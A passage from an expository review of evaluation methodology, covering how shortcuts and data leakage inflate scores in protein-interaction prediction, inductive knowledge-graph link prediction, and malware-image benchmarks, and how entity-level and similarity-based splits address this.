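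If the two entities are of different kinds, such as a drug and a protein, C2 (pairs with one new entity) divides into new drugs with known proteins and known drugs with new proteins. Holding out 20% of the drugs and 20% of the proteins leaves 64% of possible pairs with both entities known, 16% in each C2 class, and 4% with both entities new. Park and Marcotte recommended reporting a separate score for each class, which means three scores for protein pairs and four for drug-protein pairs. A safety test that holds out both attack families and tools has four corresponding classes.

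### Predicting a pair from one protein at a time

Many published models that use only protein sequences report accuracies between 95% and 99%. Bernett and colleagues doubted these figures, because binding depends on how two folded proteins fit together, which is hard to predict from sequence. They considered three explanations:

- The models detect features that allow two proteins to bind, such as matching binding sites.
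- The models learn how often each protein appears in positive pairs, and ignore whether the two proteins match.
- The models find similar proteins in the training set and copy the labels of their pairs.

Only the first would help much with proteins unlike any in training. To separate the three, Bernett and colleagues retrained six deep-learning models on seven public datasets, two from yeast and five from humans. They also ran simpler methods that could use only the shortcuts. SPRINT, the program from Li and Ilie's paper, looks for similar stretches of sequence. Random forests and support vector machines received only measures of how similar each protein was to the others. Two network algorithms used the labelled training pairs and no sequences.

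When the pairs were split at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, most of these simple methods performed about as well as the deep-learning models on the larger datasets. Two of the six deep-learning models, D-SCRIPT and Topsy-Turvy, did poorly because they overfitted.

Bernett and colleagues then estimated how accurate a model could be using label frequency alone. In a human dataset called HUANG, most proteins appear only in positive pairs or only in negative ones. As a result, 87% of the positive test pairs and 86% of the negative ones include a protein whose label was almost always the same in training. A model that got all of these pairs right and guessed the rest would have an expected accuracy of 93.25%, which is the average of 87% and 86% (86.5%) plus half of the remaining 13.5% (6.75%).

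They repeated the estimate for two other human datasets. The last column gives the median accuracy that earlier papers had reported on each dataset.

| Dataset | Positive test pairs with a one-sided protein | Negative test pairs with a one-sided protein | Expected accuracy from label frequency | Median reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUANG | 87% | 86% | 93.25% | 98.43% |
| PAN | 92% | 90% | 95.5% | 96.82% |
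| RICHOUX-STRICT | 40% | 51% | 72.75% | 77.29% |

Label frequency could therefore account for all but one to five percentage points of the reported accuracies. This estimate is on the high side, because it assumes that the shortcut never gives a wrong answer for a one-sided protein. The name RICHOUX-STRICT can also mislead. Its developers built the test set from pairs whose proteins appear fewer than three times, to remove the advantage of recognising proteins with many partners, but almost half of the proteins still occur in both training and test sets.

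Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues had tested the shortcut in earlier work, with a baseline that learns only the share of positive pairs for each protein. It scored competitively with more complex models. In one of their datasets, 94.4% of the proteins appear only in positive pairs or only in negative pairs. In the other, the yeast dataset, only 14.26% do, but many of the rest appear mostly in one kind of pair, so the baseline could still use the bias.

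The shortcut also occurs when the two entities are of different kinds. Bernett and colleagues cite Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), who studied predictions of which proteins bind to which ligands (small molecules, including most drugs). Most proteins and ligands in the data had labels that were almost all positive or almost all negative. A baseline that used only the network of known pairs, and no information about the molecules, did as well as the deep-learning models.

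Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues propose a score that reduces the benefit of the shortcut. Their score, pp_MCC, applies the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predictions and labels, to each protein separately. A model that gives the same answer for every pair involving one protein gets no credit for that protein. On a random split, pp_MCC was about as low as the ordinary coefficient was on unseen proteins. On unseen proteins, pp_MCC was even lower. The correction is probably incomplete, because a model can still distinguish one protein's pairs by how often each partner appears in positive pairs.

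### Rewiring the training network

The 93.25% estimate says how well a model could do with label frequencies, but not that the models use them. Bernett and colleagues tested this by replacing the positive training pairs with random ones and leaving the test pairs alone. If two proteins have w_u and w_v partners in the training data, the procedure joins them with probability

w_u w_v / W,

where W is the sum of the partner counts of all proteins. If W is 10,000, for example, proteins with 50 and 20 partners have a 10% chance of becoming a positive pair. Adding up these probabilities over all possible partners gives w_u, so each protein keeps its number of partners on average. The pairs themselves no longer have any biological meaning.

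After this training, performance fell only slightly for most methods, whereas a model that had depended on how two proteins fit together should have fallen to chance. The best deep-learning result was still a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative pairs) of 97%, and the simple baselines reached up to 89%. The highest scores were on HUANG and PAN, where label frequencies are most one-sided.

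SPRINT's score on the larger rewired datasets does not fit this explanation. SPRINT doesn't use the number of partners, yet its AUPR reached 84%. AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision, the share of predicted positives that are correct, against recall, the share of true positives found. A random ranking scores about 50% when half the pairs are positive. Bernett and colleagues say they cannot fully explain SPRINT's score, but they note that a protein similar to one with many partners is likely to have many partners itself, so sequence similarity may partly indicate how many partners a protein has.

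### Testing on dissimilar proteins

For their third test, Bernett and colleagues divided the proteins of each species into two blocks, with as little sequence similarity between the blocks as possible. They trained each method on pairs within one block and tested it on pairs within the other. All the test pairs were therefore C3, and the training data also lacked most close relatives of the test proteins. Every method performed at or near chance.

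The smaller training sets, about half their previous size, don't explain the collapse. When Bernett and colleagues trained instead on pairs that joined one protein from each block, the training sets were about as small, yet performance on within-block pairs was excellent overall. Here, both proteins in a test pair could appear in training, each with a partner from the other block.

The partition removes familiar proteins and similar proteins together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Bernett and colleagues conclude that the models learned no higher-level structural features. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a model could learn from one group of proteins a real binding feature that is rare or absent in another. The narrower conclusion, that what the models learned was of little use on dissimilar proteins, is well supported.

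### Where the negative pairs come from

Label frequency is often an artefact of how developers choose the negative pairs, so their sampling rule can create or remove the shortcut. Databases record interactions but seldom record that two proteins fail to bind. Park and Marcotte (2011) point out in *Revisiting the negative example sampling problem for predicting protein–protein interactions* that the possible negative pairs also vastly outnumber the positive ones, so developers have to train and test on a sample of them.

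Suppose a dataset has 1,000 proteins and 5,000 positive pairs. One protein is in 90 of those pairs and another is in two. The developer adds 5,000 negative pairs by drawing proteins uniformly at random, so each protein appears in about ten of them. About 90% of the first protein's pairs are then positive, compared with about 17% of the second's. A model that has learned these proportions can do well on new pairs without comparing the two proteins in each pair. Bernett and colleagues found this pattern in the HUANG and PAN datasets, where a few proteins have very many positive partners but the negative pairs are spread evenly.

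In their own dataset, Bernett and colleagues matched the negatives to the positives. They put each protein into a pool as many times as it has positive partners, then drew negative pairs from the pool. In the example, the first protein would appear in about 90 negative pairs and the second in about two, so roughly half of each protein's pairs would be positive. The match holds only on average, so a protein with two expected negatives can easily end up with none. If the pairs were then split at random, that protein's label frequency would still help a model predict its labels. Bernett and colleagues prevent this by also keeping each protein in a single part of the data. Matching may also mislabel some pairs, because it often pairs two proteins that each have many partners, and some of these negatives could be interactions that nobody has found yet.

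Another common way to choose negative pairs is to combine proteins from different parts of the cell, since they are unlikely to meet. This lowers the risk of mislabelling a real interaction, but Bernett and colleagues, citing Ben-Hur and Noble, note that it makes the task too easy. A model can separate the classes by learning where in the cell each protein belongs. Holding out proteins may not remove this shortcut, because a new protein's sequence can also indicate its location.

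The source of the negatives therefore matters even when a transductive test is appropriate. Park and Marcotte accept ordinary cross-validation for anyone interested only in C1 pairs. But if a protein's 90% positive share comes from the sampling rule, it will not hold when a biologist runs the model on all of that protein's possible partners. The C1 score would then be too high even for proteins the model saw in training. The difference between proteins is partly real, since some do bind many partners, but it also reflects which proteins researchers have chosen to study.

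### Scores since 2024

Bernett and colleagues released a dataset designed to block these shortcuts, with 163,192 training pairs, 59,260 validation pairs and 52,048 test pairs. No protein occurs in more than one part, sequence similarity between the parts is low, and the negatives match the positives. Half the pairs are positive, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the best method they tested reached 56%.

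Newer models do better on this dataset. Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau*, trained several models on it with inputs from ESM-2, a protein language model that converts each sequence into vectors of numbers. With these inputs, the accuracy of two architectures from the 2024 study rose from about 0.53 to 0.633 for Richoux and 0.628 for D-SCRIPT. The best model, TUnA, had an accuracy of 0.645 and an AUPR of 0.692. The more complex models all scored between about 0.61 and 0.65 despite their different designs, so Reim and colleagues attribute the gain to the ESM-2 inputs.

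In *PLM-interact*, Liu, Young and colleagues (2025) retrained ESM-2 to read both protein sequences together rather than encode each one separately. On the same test set, their model matched TUnA, with an AUPR of 0.69 and an AUROC of 0.70, although computing limits restricted them to 80% of the training set. The highest accuracy that Reim and colleagues mention is 0.68, from a model that combines protein sequences with text. Text about a protein may name its known partners, so that result would need a check for a different kind of leakage.

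Sequence-based models can therefore now do better than chance on dissimilar proteins, but an accuracy of 0.65 is still too low for a large screen. With a precision of 0.672 and a recall of 0.580, TUnA would find 580 of the interactions among 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative pairs, and wrongly flag about 283 of the negatives. If there were ten negatives for every positive and the error rates stayed the same, only 17% of its predicted interactions would be correct. HIPPIE records interactions for about one in 300 of all possible human protein pairs, and at that ratio less than 1% of the predictions would be correct. Randomly chosen negatives might be easier to reject than matched ones, which would raise these percentages somewhat.

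Even this dataset leaves some similarity between training and test proteins. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026), in *Addendum*, scored the remaining similarity at 0.3642, compared with 0.0465 when the same data was split by DataSAIL, their tool for separating similar entities. Low sequence similarity may not be enough, since *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024) found that 30% of test complexes still had a near-duplicate binding surface in training after a split that kept sequence similarity low. Some of the improvement from 0.56 to 0.65 could therefore come from similarity that the better inputs make easier to detect.

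Developers also test on other species, which makes models look better. Liu and colleagues trained on human pairs and had an AUPR of 0.706 on yeast and 0.722 on the bacterium *E. coli*. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.69 above, because the test sets have ten negatives for every positive, so a random ranking would score about 0.09 instead of 0.5. Many of the test proteins, though new to the model, have human relatives, and performance rose with their similarity to the training proteins. The negatives are random pairs, so a model may also gain from recognising the kinds of protein that tend to have many partners. *A paired sequence language model for protein-protein interaction modeling*, which presents the 2026 model PPLM, also reports results on five species, which are not comparable with the 0.65 for the same reasons.

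Reim and colleagues suggest that reliable predictions may need other inputs, such as protein structure. *Predicting protein protein interactions in the human proteome* (2025) describes a screen of 200 million human protein pairs that predicted 17,849 interactions. It combined predicted structures with coevolution, the tendency of interacting proteins to change together as they evolve. Its results neither confirm nor contradict the plateau at 0.65, because the screen selects a small number of promising pairs from a very large population, while methods tested on the leakage-free dataset must classify every pair in a balanced sample. *Sequence-based protein-protein interaction prediction and its applications in drug discovery* (2025) proposes comparing methods on interactions that are not yet in any public database, similar to the blind competitions in protein structure prediction.

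## How are inductive splits built for knowledge graphs, and how have they failed?

Each fact in a knowledge graph also links two entities, a subject and an object, as in (*Blade Runner*, director, Ridley Scott). Researchers hold out entities from these graphs much as they hold out proteins. But the best-known inductive benchmarks were easier than they looked, partly because of how their builders sampled the graphs and partly because of how researchers scored the answers.

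### Link prediction as a ranking task

To test link prediction, an evaluator hides one entity in a true fact and asks the model for it, as in (*Blade Runner*, director, ?). The model scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer, and the evaluator records the rank of the correct one. Most evaluators also ask the reverse question, (?, director, Ridley Scott). Because that question has several correct answers, they first remove the other films that the graph lists as his, so that a model isn't penalised for ranking *Alien* above *Blade Runner*.

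Papers usually report one of two averages. *Hits@10* is the share of questions for which the correct answer ranks in the top ten. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, so a correct answer ranked first counts much more than one ranked lower. If the correct answers to three questions rank 1st, 4th and 20th, Hits@10 is 67% and MRR is (1 + 1/4 + 1/20)/3, or about 0.43.

A model has no trained vector for a new entity, so it must rely on other information, such as patterns among relations. Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction*, give the example of a rule that a film has the same genre as its prequel. The rule doesn't refer to any particular film or genre, so a model can learn it from one set of films and apply it to another. By contrast, a rule that people born in Amsterdam are Dutch can't be applied in a graph that doesn't include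 Amsterdam.

Even the prequel rule works only if the model is given some facts about the new film, which the inference graph supplies. *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning* (Teru, Denis and Hamilton, 2020) introduced GraIL, a model that predicts the relation between two entities using only the pattern of links in the part of the graph around them. Models that use a written description of the entity, such as KEPLER, can work without any facts about it in the graph, although the underlying language model may have been trained on text about the entity.

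### Building a fully inductive benchmark

Teru and colleagues also built the benchmarks that most later papers use. Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe the procedure, which starts from an existing transductive dataset:

1. Pick a few seed entities at random and collect the entities within two links of each, adding at most 50 per seed at each step. The facts that connect them form the training graph.
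2. Delete the training entities from the full graph, along with every fact that mentions them.
3. Sample a second graph from what remains in the same way, and drop any fact whose relation does not occur in the training graph.
4. Divide the second graph at random into known facts, which form the inference graph, and test facts.

The model trains on the first graph only. Builders differ over where to get the validation facts. Ali and colleagues divided their second graph into about 55% known facts, 20% validation facts and 25% test facts, so developers who use this split tune their models on the graph they later test on. Shomer and colleagues take validation facts from the training graph instead, so the second graph stays unseen until the test.

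The resulting datasets can be small. FB15k-237, a common transductive dataset drawn from the Freebase database, has 14,541 entities and 272,115 training facts. Its smallest inductive version, v1, has a training graph with 1,594 entities and 4,245 facts, and a second graph with 1,093 entities, 1,993 known facts and 205 test facts. Asking about each test fact in both directions gives 410 questions, so a Hits@10 of 60% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

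Teru and colleagues made four versions each of FB15k-237, WN18RR (relations between word meanings) and NELL-995 (general facts). *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) still calls these versions the standard inductive benchmarks, though it also tests on stricter ones.

Step 2 discards every fact that joins a training entity to a remaining one, just as a fully inductive split of protein pairs discards pairs in which only one protein appeared in training. In a knowledge graph, these facts are also links that models reason over, so discarding them changes the routes between the entities that are left.

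### Adding new entities to an existing graph

A semi-inductive benchmark can leave the graph almost intact, because it needs to remove only a few entities. To build Wikidata5M-SI, Kochsiek and Gemulla (2023, *A Benchmark for Semi-Inductive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*) removed 500 entities for validation and 500 for testing, which left a training graph of 4.6 million entities and 20.6 million facts. They chose entities with 11 to 20 facts each, since a famous entity is unlikely to be new to a real system.

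They kept 11 facts about each held-out entity. Each fact in turn becomes the test question, and the model may receive up to ten of the others as context, which gives 5,500 questions in each set. The evaluator can also decide whether the model sees the entity's name, a full description or no text at all. (Their starting point, Wikidata5M, had a supposedly transductive test set that included some unseen entities, so they had to remove those facts first.)

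The table gives the MRR of three of their models. DistMult + ERAvg represents a new entity by combining the vectors of the relations and entities in the new entity's known facts. KGT5 generates the name of the answer from the entity's description, and KGT5-context also uses the known facts.

| Model | Text | Rare entities seen in training | New, no facts | New, 1 fact | New, 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
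| DistMult + ERAvg | none | 0.512 | – | 0.171 | 0.333 |
| KGT5 | description | 0.728 | 0.470 | – | – |
| KGT5-context | description | 0.777 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.437 |

All three do much worse on new entities. Descriptions help more than facts do, but partly because they often contain or imply the answer. Kochsiek and Gemulla checked 100 questions and found that the description contained the answer to 44 and implied it for another 10, so a high score with descriptions partly measures reading comprehension.

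The choice of comparison matters too. DistMult + ERAvg had a lower MRR on the whole transductive test set (0.294) than on new entities with ten known facts (0.333), although new entities aren't easier. Many transductive questions ask for one more answer to a relation that already has several, such as another award for a much-decorated actor, and models do worse on these than on questions such as where someone was born. Kochsiek and Gemulla therefore compared new entities with rare ones that the model had seen, which removes most of this difference.

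### A proximity score that ignores relations

Shomer and colleagues found that a simple formula with no training could do well on most fully inductive benchmarks. The formula, *personalised PageRank*, measures how close each entity is to the one in the question. Imagine a walker who starts at that entity. At each step the walker jumps back to the start with probability a, and otherwise follows a random link in either direction. An entity's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

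score(v) = a × [P_0(v) + (1 − a)P_1(v) + (1 − a)²P_2(v) + …],

where P_k(v) is the probability that a walker who never jumps back is at v after k steps. Longer walks count for less. If a is 0.15, the factor (1 − a)^k is 0.72 for two steps and 0.44 for five.

Suppose the inference graph has four entities joined by three facts: (*Alien*, director, Ridley Scott), (Ridley Scott, citizen of, United Kingdom) and (London, capital of, United Kingdom). The question is (*Alien*, country of origin, ?). Starting from *Alien* with a equal to 0.15, the scores are:

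| Entity | Links from *Alien* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 0 | 0.302 |
| Ridley Scott | 1 | 0.358 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0.238 |
| London | 3 | 0.101 |

The formula correctly ranks the United Kingdom above London, but it also ranks Ridley Scott above the United Kingdom. It would give the same list if the question were who composed the film's music, because it does not use the relation.

On the original FB15k-237, this formula ranks the correct answer in the top ten for only 2.7% of questions, compared with 66.6% for the best trained model. On the four inductive versions of FB15k-237, it averages 42.7%, while the best trained models still average about 66%. On the first inductive version of WN18RR, it reaches 77.1%, compared with 82.6% for the best model. On the larger ILPC dataset, whose builders divided the entities at random instead of sampling around seeds, it outperforms the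 best model, 22.5% to 14.6%.

Shomer and colleagues traced this to distances in the graph. In the inductive versions, correct answers are about as far from the entity in the question as they were in the original graph, but wrong answers are much further away. Across 25 datasets, the gap between the two average distances correlated with the formula's Hits@10 at 0.87.

The four-entity example shows how the gap can arise. Suppose the full graph also contained the National Philharmonic Orchestra, which performed the score of *Alien* and was based in London. London and the United Kingdom would then each be two links from *Alien* and score 0.145. If the builder puts the orchestra in the training graph, step 2 deletes it from the rest. London is then three links away, and the formula gives the two candidates different scores.

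Shomer and colleagues found that correct answers tend to have more short routes to the entity in the question than wrong answers do, so when deleting an entity cuts one of those routes, the distance often stays the same. They also tried 17 settings of the usual procedure on FB15k-237, varying the number of seeds and the cap on neighbours. The formula's Hits@10 never fell below 16.6%, and it was that low only when the training graph shrank to 7,599 facts.

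### Sampling by clusters

To fix this, they divide the full graph into clusters with many links inside them and few between them. One cluster becomes the training graph, and one or two others become separate test graphs. Removing a cluster deletes few routes between entities in the others. The table compares Hits@10 (in %) on the usual benchmarks and the new ones. Its FB15k-237 datasets contain new relations as well as new entities.

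| Method | WN18RR, usual (mean) | WN18RR, new graph 1 | WN18RR, new graph 2 | FB15k-237, usual (mean) | FB15k-237, new (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised PageRank | 66.0 | 66.2 | 24.0 | 21.4 | 10.8 |
| Neural LP | 67.6 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 16.2 | 20.0 |
| NodePiece | 29.8 | 29.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| InGram | 49.9 | 38.0 | 8.0 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| RED-GNN | 70.6 | 72.9 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
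| NBFNet | 72.2 | 75.5 | 29.4 | 24.8 | 26.9 |

On FB15k-237, the new sampling halves the formula's score. Graph size doesn't explain the drop, because the new test graphs have fewer entities than the old ones, which should make it easier to reach the top ten by luck.

The remedy worked only on the second of the two WN18RR graphs. On the first, the formula still scores 66.2%, as high as on the usual versions. Proximity was already informative in the original WN18RR, where the formula scores 46.2%, so a sampling method that preserves the original distances cannot remove the shortcut entirely.

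Shomer and colleagues conclude that removing the shortcut has "a large negative effect" on performance, but the evidence is mixed. Scores for the five trained methods fell by an average of 43% on WN18RR, but on FB15k-237 three rose and two fell, for an average change of about −1.5%. The old and new graphs also differ in size and density, so a change in score doesn't show how much a method had relied on proximity.

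The change in ranking is more informative. InGram ranked first on the usual FB15k-237 datasets but ranks third on the new ones, behind RED-GNN and NBFNet. The new datasets also show that trained methods can learn much more than proximity. On two test graphs from HetioNet, a biomedical database, personalised PageRank scores about 3% and 2%, while NBFNet scores 73% and 77%.

### Ranking against 50 random candidates

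Ott and colleagues found a separate fault in the scoring. GraIL has to extract a new subgraph for every candidate, so ranking all the entities in a graph can take many hours. Teru and colleagues therefore ranked each correct answer against only 49 other candidates, drawn at random. Most later papers copied this, including those about models fast enough to rank every entity.

When the correct answer is ranked against only 49 random candidates, the top ten is easy to reach, and a model that guesses will put the answer there 20% of the time. Suppose a better model ranks the correct answer 200th among all 1,093 entities in the smallest FB15k-237 test graph. On average, about nine of the 49 random candidates (49 × 199/1,092) will rank above the answer, so it will place around tenth in the list of 50.

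Random candidates are also often of the wrong type. If the question is the genre of *Star Wars*, the list may contain countries, artists and professions but hardly any other genres. Ott and colleagues built a baseline that uses only type. It learns how often entities that have one relation also have another. For example, anything with a capital city also has a currency. When the question is whom someone married, the baseline would give a high rank to everybody with a place of birth.

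The table shows average Hits@10 on the four inductive versions of FB15k-237, first with 50 random candidates and then with all entities. AnyBURL is a program that learns explicit rules like the one about prequels.

| Method | 50 random candidates | All entities |
|---|---|---|
| Type-only baseline | 93.8% | 30.0% |
| NodePiece | 92.6% | 45.0% |
| AnyBURL | 75.3% | 58.4% |

When methods ranked 50 candidates, the type-only baseline had the highest average of the 14 methods Ott and colleagues compared. It came third on NELL-995 but thirteenth on WN18RR, where the entities are word meanings and have no clear types. Ranking all entities instead reversed the order of NodePiece and AnyBURL. Ott and colleagues suggest that NodePiece may mostly learn types, since it represents an entity largely by the relations it takes part in. When ranking all entities, NBFNet lost about 26 points on FB15k-237 but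 was the best method there.

This scoring also made new entities look easier than familiar ones. A Hits@10 of 93% on an inductive version of FB15k-237 is above the best transductive figure of 66.6%, but the transductive model ranked about 14,500 candidates instead of 50.

For models too slow to rank every entity, Ott and colleagues published lists of 50 wrong answers of the right type. For a question about the genre of the band Oasis, the wrong answers include pop rock, hip hop and death metal. With these lists, NBFNet has the best average on all three groups of datasets, and NodePiece again falls behind AnyBURL.

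Better scoring does not fix faulty sampling. Shomer and colleagues already ranked all entities when they measured how well personalised PageRank performed, so a benchmark can have faulty sampling without faulty scoring, or the reverse.

### What the inference graph reveals about the answer

Newer models can handle graphs in which even the relations are new. ULTRA, MOTIF and TRIX are *graph foundation models*, which train on several graphs and then answer questions about others without further training. They build a second graph whose nodes are relations and whose links record how those relations share entities, for instance that the object of one is often the subject of another. The models compute a vector for each relation from these links, so they don't need a stored one. MOTIF also records patterns among three or more relations, and TRIX records which entities connect each pair of relations.

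Researchers usually test these models on a suite of 57 benchmarks, of which 16 were built as transductive datasets, 18 with new entities, and 23 with both new entities and new relations. *KGPFN* (2026), which presents a newer model, uses a suite with the same make-up and calls only the last group "fully inductive". *THOR* (Yu, Lu and Yang, 2026) does the same, and calls a split with new entities and known relations "semi-inductive", even if the training and test entities don't overlap.

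Gregucci, Theeb and colleagues audited this suite in *Half a Link can Be Enough to Predict a Whole Link* (June 2026). They divided the questions by what the inference graph already contains. Suppose the test fact is (*Alien*, genre, science fiction) and the question is (*Alien*, genre, ?). The *answer half* is seen if the inference graph lists another film as science fiction. The *query half* is seen if it lists another genre for *Alien*, such as horror. The inference graph never contains the test fact itself, so a seen half does not count as leakage.

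The table gives the average share of questions of each type across all 57 benchmarks. The MRR figures cover only the 51 benchmarks that contain all four types and that the models did not train on.

| Seen in the inference graph | Share of questions | ULTRA | MOTIF | TRIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 40.9% | 0.392 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| Answer half only | 26.5% | 0.547 | 0.529 | 0.561 |
| Query half only | 25.5% | 0.133 | 0.164 | 0.184 |
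| Neither half | 7.1% | 0.245 | 0.267 | 0.268 |
| All questions | 100% | 0.358 | 0.359 | 0.378 |

Test questions therefore still vary a lot in how much information a model has about the answer, even when entities are held out. The mix of questions is a by-product of how each builder split the data. The share of questions with both halves seen ranges from zero in two of the benchmarks to 98% in HetioNet.

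A seen answer half helps even before a model has learned anything about graphs. Gregucci and colleagues froze most of ULTRA at random weights and trained only its final scoring layer. Its MRR was 0.419 with only the answer half seen and 0.129 with only the query half seen. Full training raised the first figure to 0.547 and barely changed the second. A seen query half can even mislead the model, which tends to favour known answers. In one benchmark, a known answer outscored the missing one on 91% of the questions with only the query half seen.

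Some of this gap may arise because the questions differ in difficulty. If *Alien* has no other listed genre, asking for its genre is an "answer half only" question. Asking which film is science fiction tests the same fact as a "query half only" question, but with far more possible answers, because there are far more films than genres. But Gregucci and colleagues report that the advantage of a seen answer half remains after they account for how many links an entity has and whether a relation allows one answer or many.

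ULTRA and MOTIF have almost the same overall average, at 0.358 and 0.359, but MOTIF leads by 0.267 to 0.245 when neither half is seen and by 0.164 to 0.133 when only the answer half is unseen. With neither half seen, MOTIF scores higher on 37 of the 51 benchmarks and ULTRA on 11, so the lead does not depend on a few outliers. The lead is less certain where the relations are also new. MOTIF leads on 11 of those benchmarks and ULTRA on eight, and one benchmark accounts for about three-quarters of MOTIF's average lead. Some of these scores are also based on few questions, such as the 128 in WK-25.

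Further training can reverse the models' ranking. Gregucci and colleagues trained each model on the training graphs supplied with the benchmarks in the new-relations group. When neither half was seen, ULTRA's MRR rose from 0.214 to 0.250 and MOTIF's from 0.229 to 0.235, while TRIX's fell from 0.235 to 0.189.

Some of the 51 benchmarks also overlap with the models' training data. The audit leaves out FB15k-237 and WN18RR because these models usually train on them, but it keeps the inductive versions that Teru and colleagues cut from those same graphs. A test fact in one of these versions may therefore have been a training fact for the model. Shomer and colleagues had noticed this problem with their own datasets and retrained ULTRA without the parent graph of each one. Hits@10 fell by up to 4.7 percentage points on the CoDEx-M datasets and by 2.5 points or less on the others. The drops are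 probably small because ULTRA stores no vectors for individual entities. Even without the parent graph, it scored between 64% and 70% on the new FB15k-237 graphs, where no model trained on that benchmark alone exceeded 34%.

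## Does holding out entities test more than interpolation?

The inductive versions of FB15k-237 take both their training entities and their held-out entities from Freebase. A good score shows that a model can handle films it has not seen, but not that it can handle a different kind of database. The model may therefore still be only interpolating between familiar cases, depending on how the evaluator chose the held-out entities and on what "interpolating" means.

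### Three levels of novelty

A test set can contain:

- new records of known entities, such as Ana's next message;
- new entities from the same population, such as another customer of the same company;
- new entities from a different population, such as customers in a country that the company has just entered.

The random-effects model shows how much these levels can differ. With both variances equal to 1, the expected squared error was 1.09 for a known entity with ten records and 2.00 for a new one. Now suppose that entities in the new population have offsets with mean d and variance t², instead of mean zero and variance s_u². The system still guesses an offset of zero, so its expected squared error is

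s_e² + t² + d².

If t² is 1 and d is 2, the error is 6.00. The original dataset contains no information about d, so this larger error can't be predicted from the inductive score of 2.00. The calculation also assumes that f is the same in the new population, which may not be true.

Holding out entities at random gives an inductive split, but it tests only new entities from the same population. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 users write in Spanish, and the evaluator holds out 200 users at random. About ten Spanish speakers will be in the test set and 40 in training. The chance that all 50 end up in the test set is below 0.2^50, or about one in 10^35, so the score will almost certainly not measure how the detector handles a language it has not seen.

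### What counts as interpolation

Under the geometric definition, a model interpolates when a test point lies inside the *convex hull* of the training points and extrapolates when it lies outside. With one measurement per record, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training points. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and more dimensions give it more ways to be extreme. Suppose there are 100 training points and the measurements are independent of one another. A new point falls within the training range on one measurement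 with probability 99/101, or 98%. The probability that it does so on every measurement is 82% for ten measurements and below 2% for 200. The chance of being inside the hull is lower still, because the hull doesn't fill the box that these ranges define.

They also cite a theorem about points distributed uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. If there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points, the probability that a new point falls inside their hull tends to zero as d grows. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

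Even if real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, a new image can still require extrapolation when that part is curved. For example, a single number, the angle, locates a point on a circle, yet a new point on the circle always lies outside the polygon formed by the others. Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of training points needed for interpolation depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

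Using the features that a neural network has learned doesn't help much either. One network converts each image into 512 numbers. With ten of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, were inside the hull of about a million training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test data share a distribution. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image test points fall outside the convex hull of the training data even with 64 features, but it describes the extent of extrapolation as "significant yet limited". The distance from a test point to the training data is therefore more informative than whether the point lies inside the hull.

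Under the geometric definition, even an ordinary random split of photographs tests extrapolation, and models do well on it. Calling an inductive benchmark a test of extrapolation in this sense is true but doesn't distinguish it from a transductive one. People who say that a benchmark tests "only interpolation" usually mean something looser, that the test cases resemble the training cases. A third use, the "interpolation regime", refers to a model that fits its training data with zero error. Each claim needs different evidence:

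| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model fits its training data perfectly | The training error |
| The test points lie between the training points | The convex hull |
| The test entities come from a familiar population | How the evaluator chose them |
| Each test entity has a close relative in training | A measure of similarity between entities |

The last two matter most for judging an inductive split.

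### Near-duplicates with different identifiers

Even a correct split by identifier can leave almost the same entity in both the training and test sets. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited ten datasets that present programs as images, most of them by turning each program's bytes into pixels. The usual task is to identify a malicious program's family. Developers often remove duplicates by comparing file hashes, short fingerprints computed from the whole file. But two Android apps that differ only in a signing certificate and a version string have different hashes and can produce identical images.

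In MalNet-Tiny, a dataset whose developers had removed repeated hashes, 14.9% of test images were pixel-identical to a training image. In another dataset, MaleVis, 50.6% of test images had an identical or nearly identical training image. Larson and Leach retrained classifiers on seven of the datasets after grouping near-duplicates. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five, and the change on the other two was not significant. Smaller training sets don't explain the drop, because adding copies of training images did not raise accuracy.

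Whether two entities are near-duplicates can depend on what the model receives as input. In one set of programs, 19.7% had a near-duplicate when represented as images, compared with 2.2% when represented as lists of extracted features. Removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy by about ten points with the images but did not lower it with the features.

Protein datasets have the same problem. *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* describes ten database entries for a single enzyme and its inhibitor that differ only by single mutations. Splitting the data by the identifier of each interaction left 86% of test interactions with a near-duplicate binding surface in the training set. Splitting by database entry reduced this to 65%, still far more than the 30% left by the sequence-similarity split described earlier.

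### Splitting by similarity with DataSAIL

To avoid near-duplicates, an evaluator can hold out whole groups of similar entities. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, turned this into an optimisation problem and released software that finds approximate solutions. They measure the leakage of a split as

L = the sum of sim(x, y) × size(x) × size(y) over all pairs x, y in different parts.

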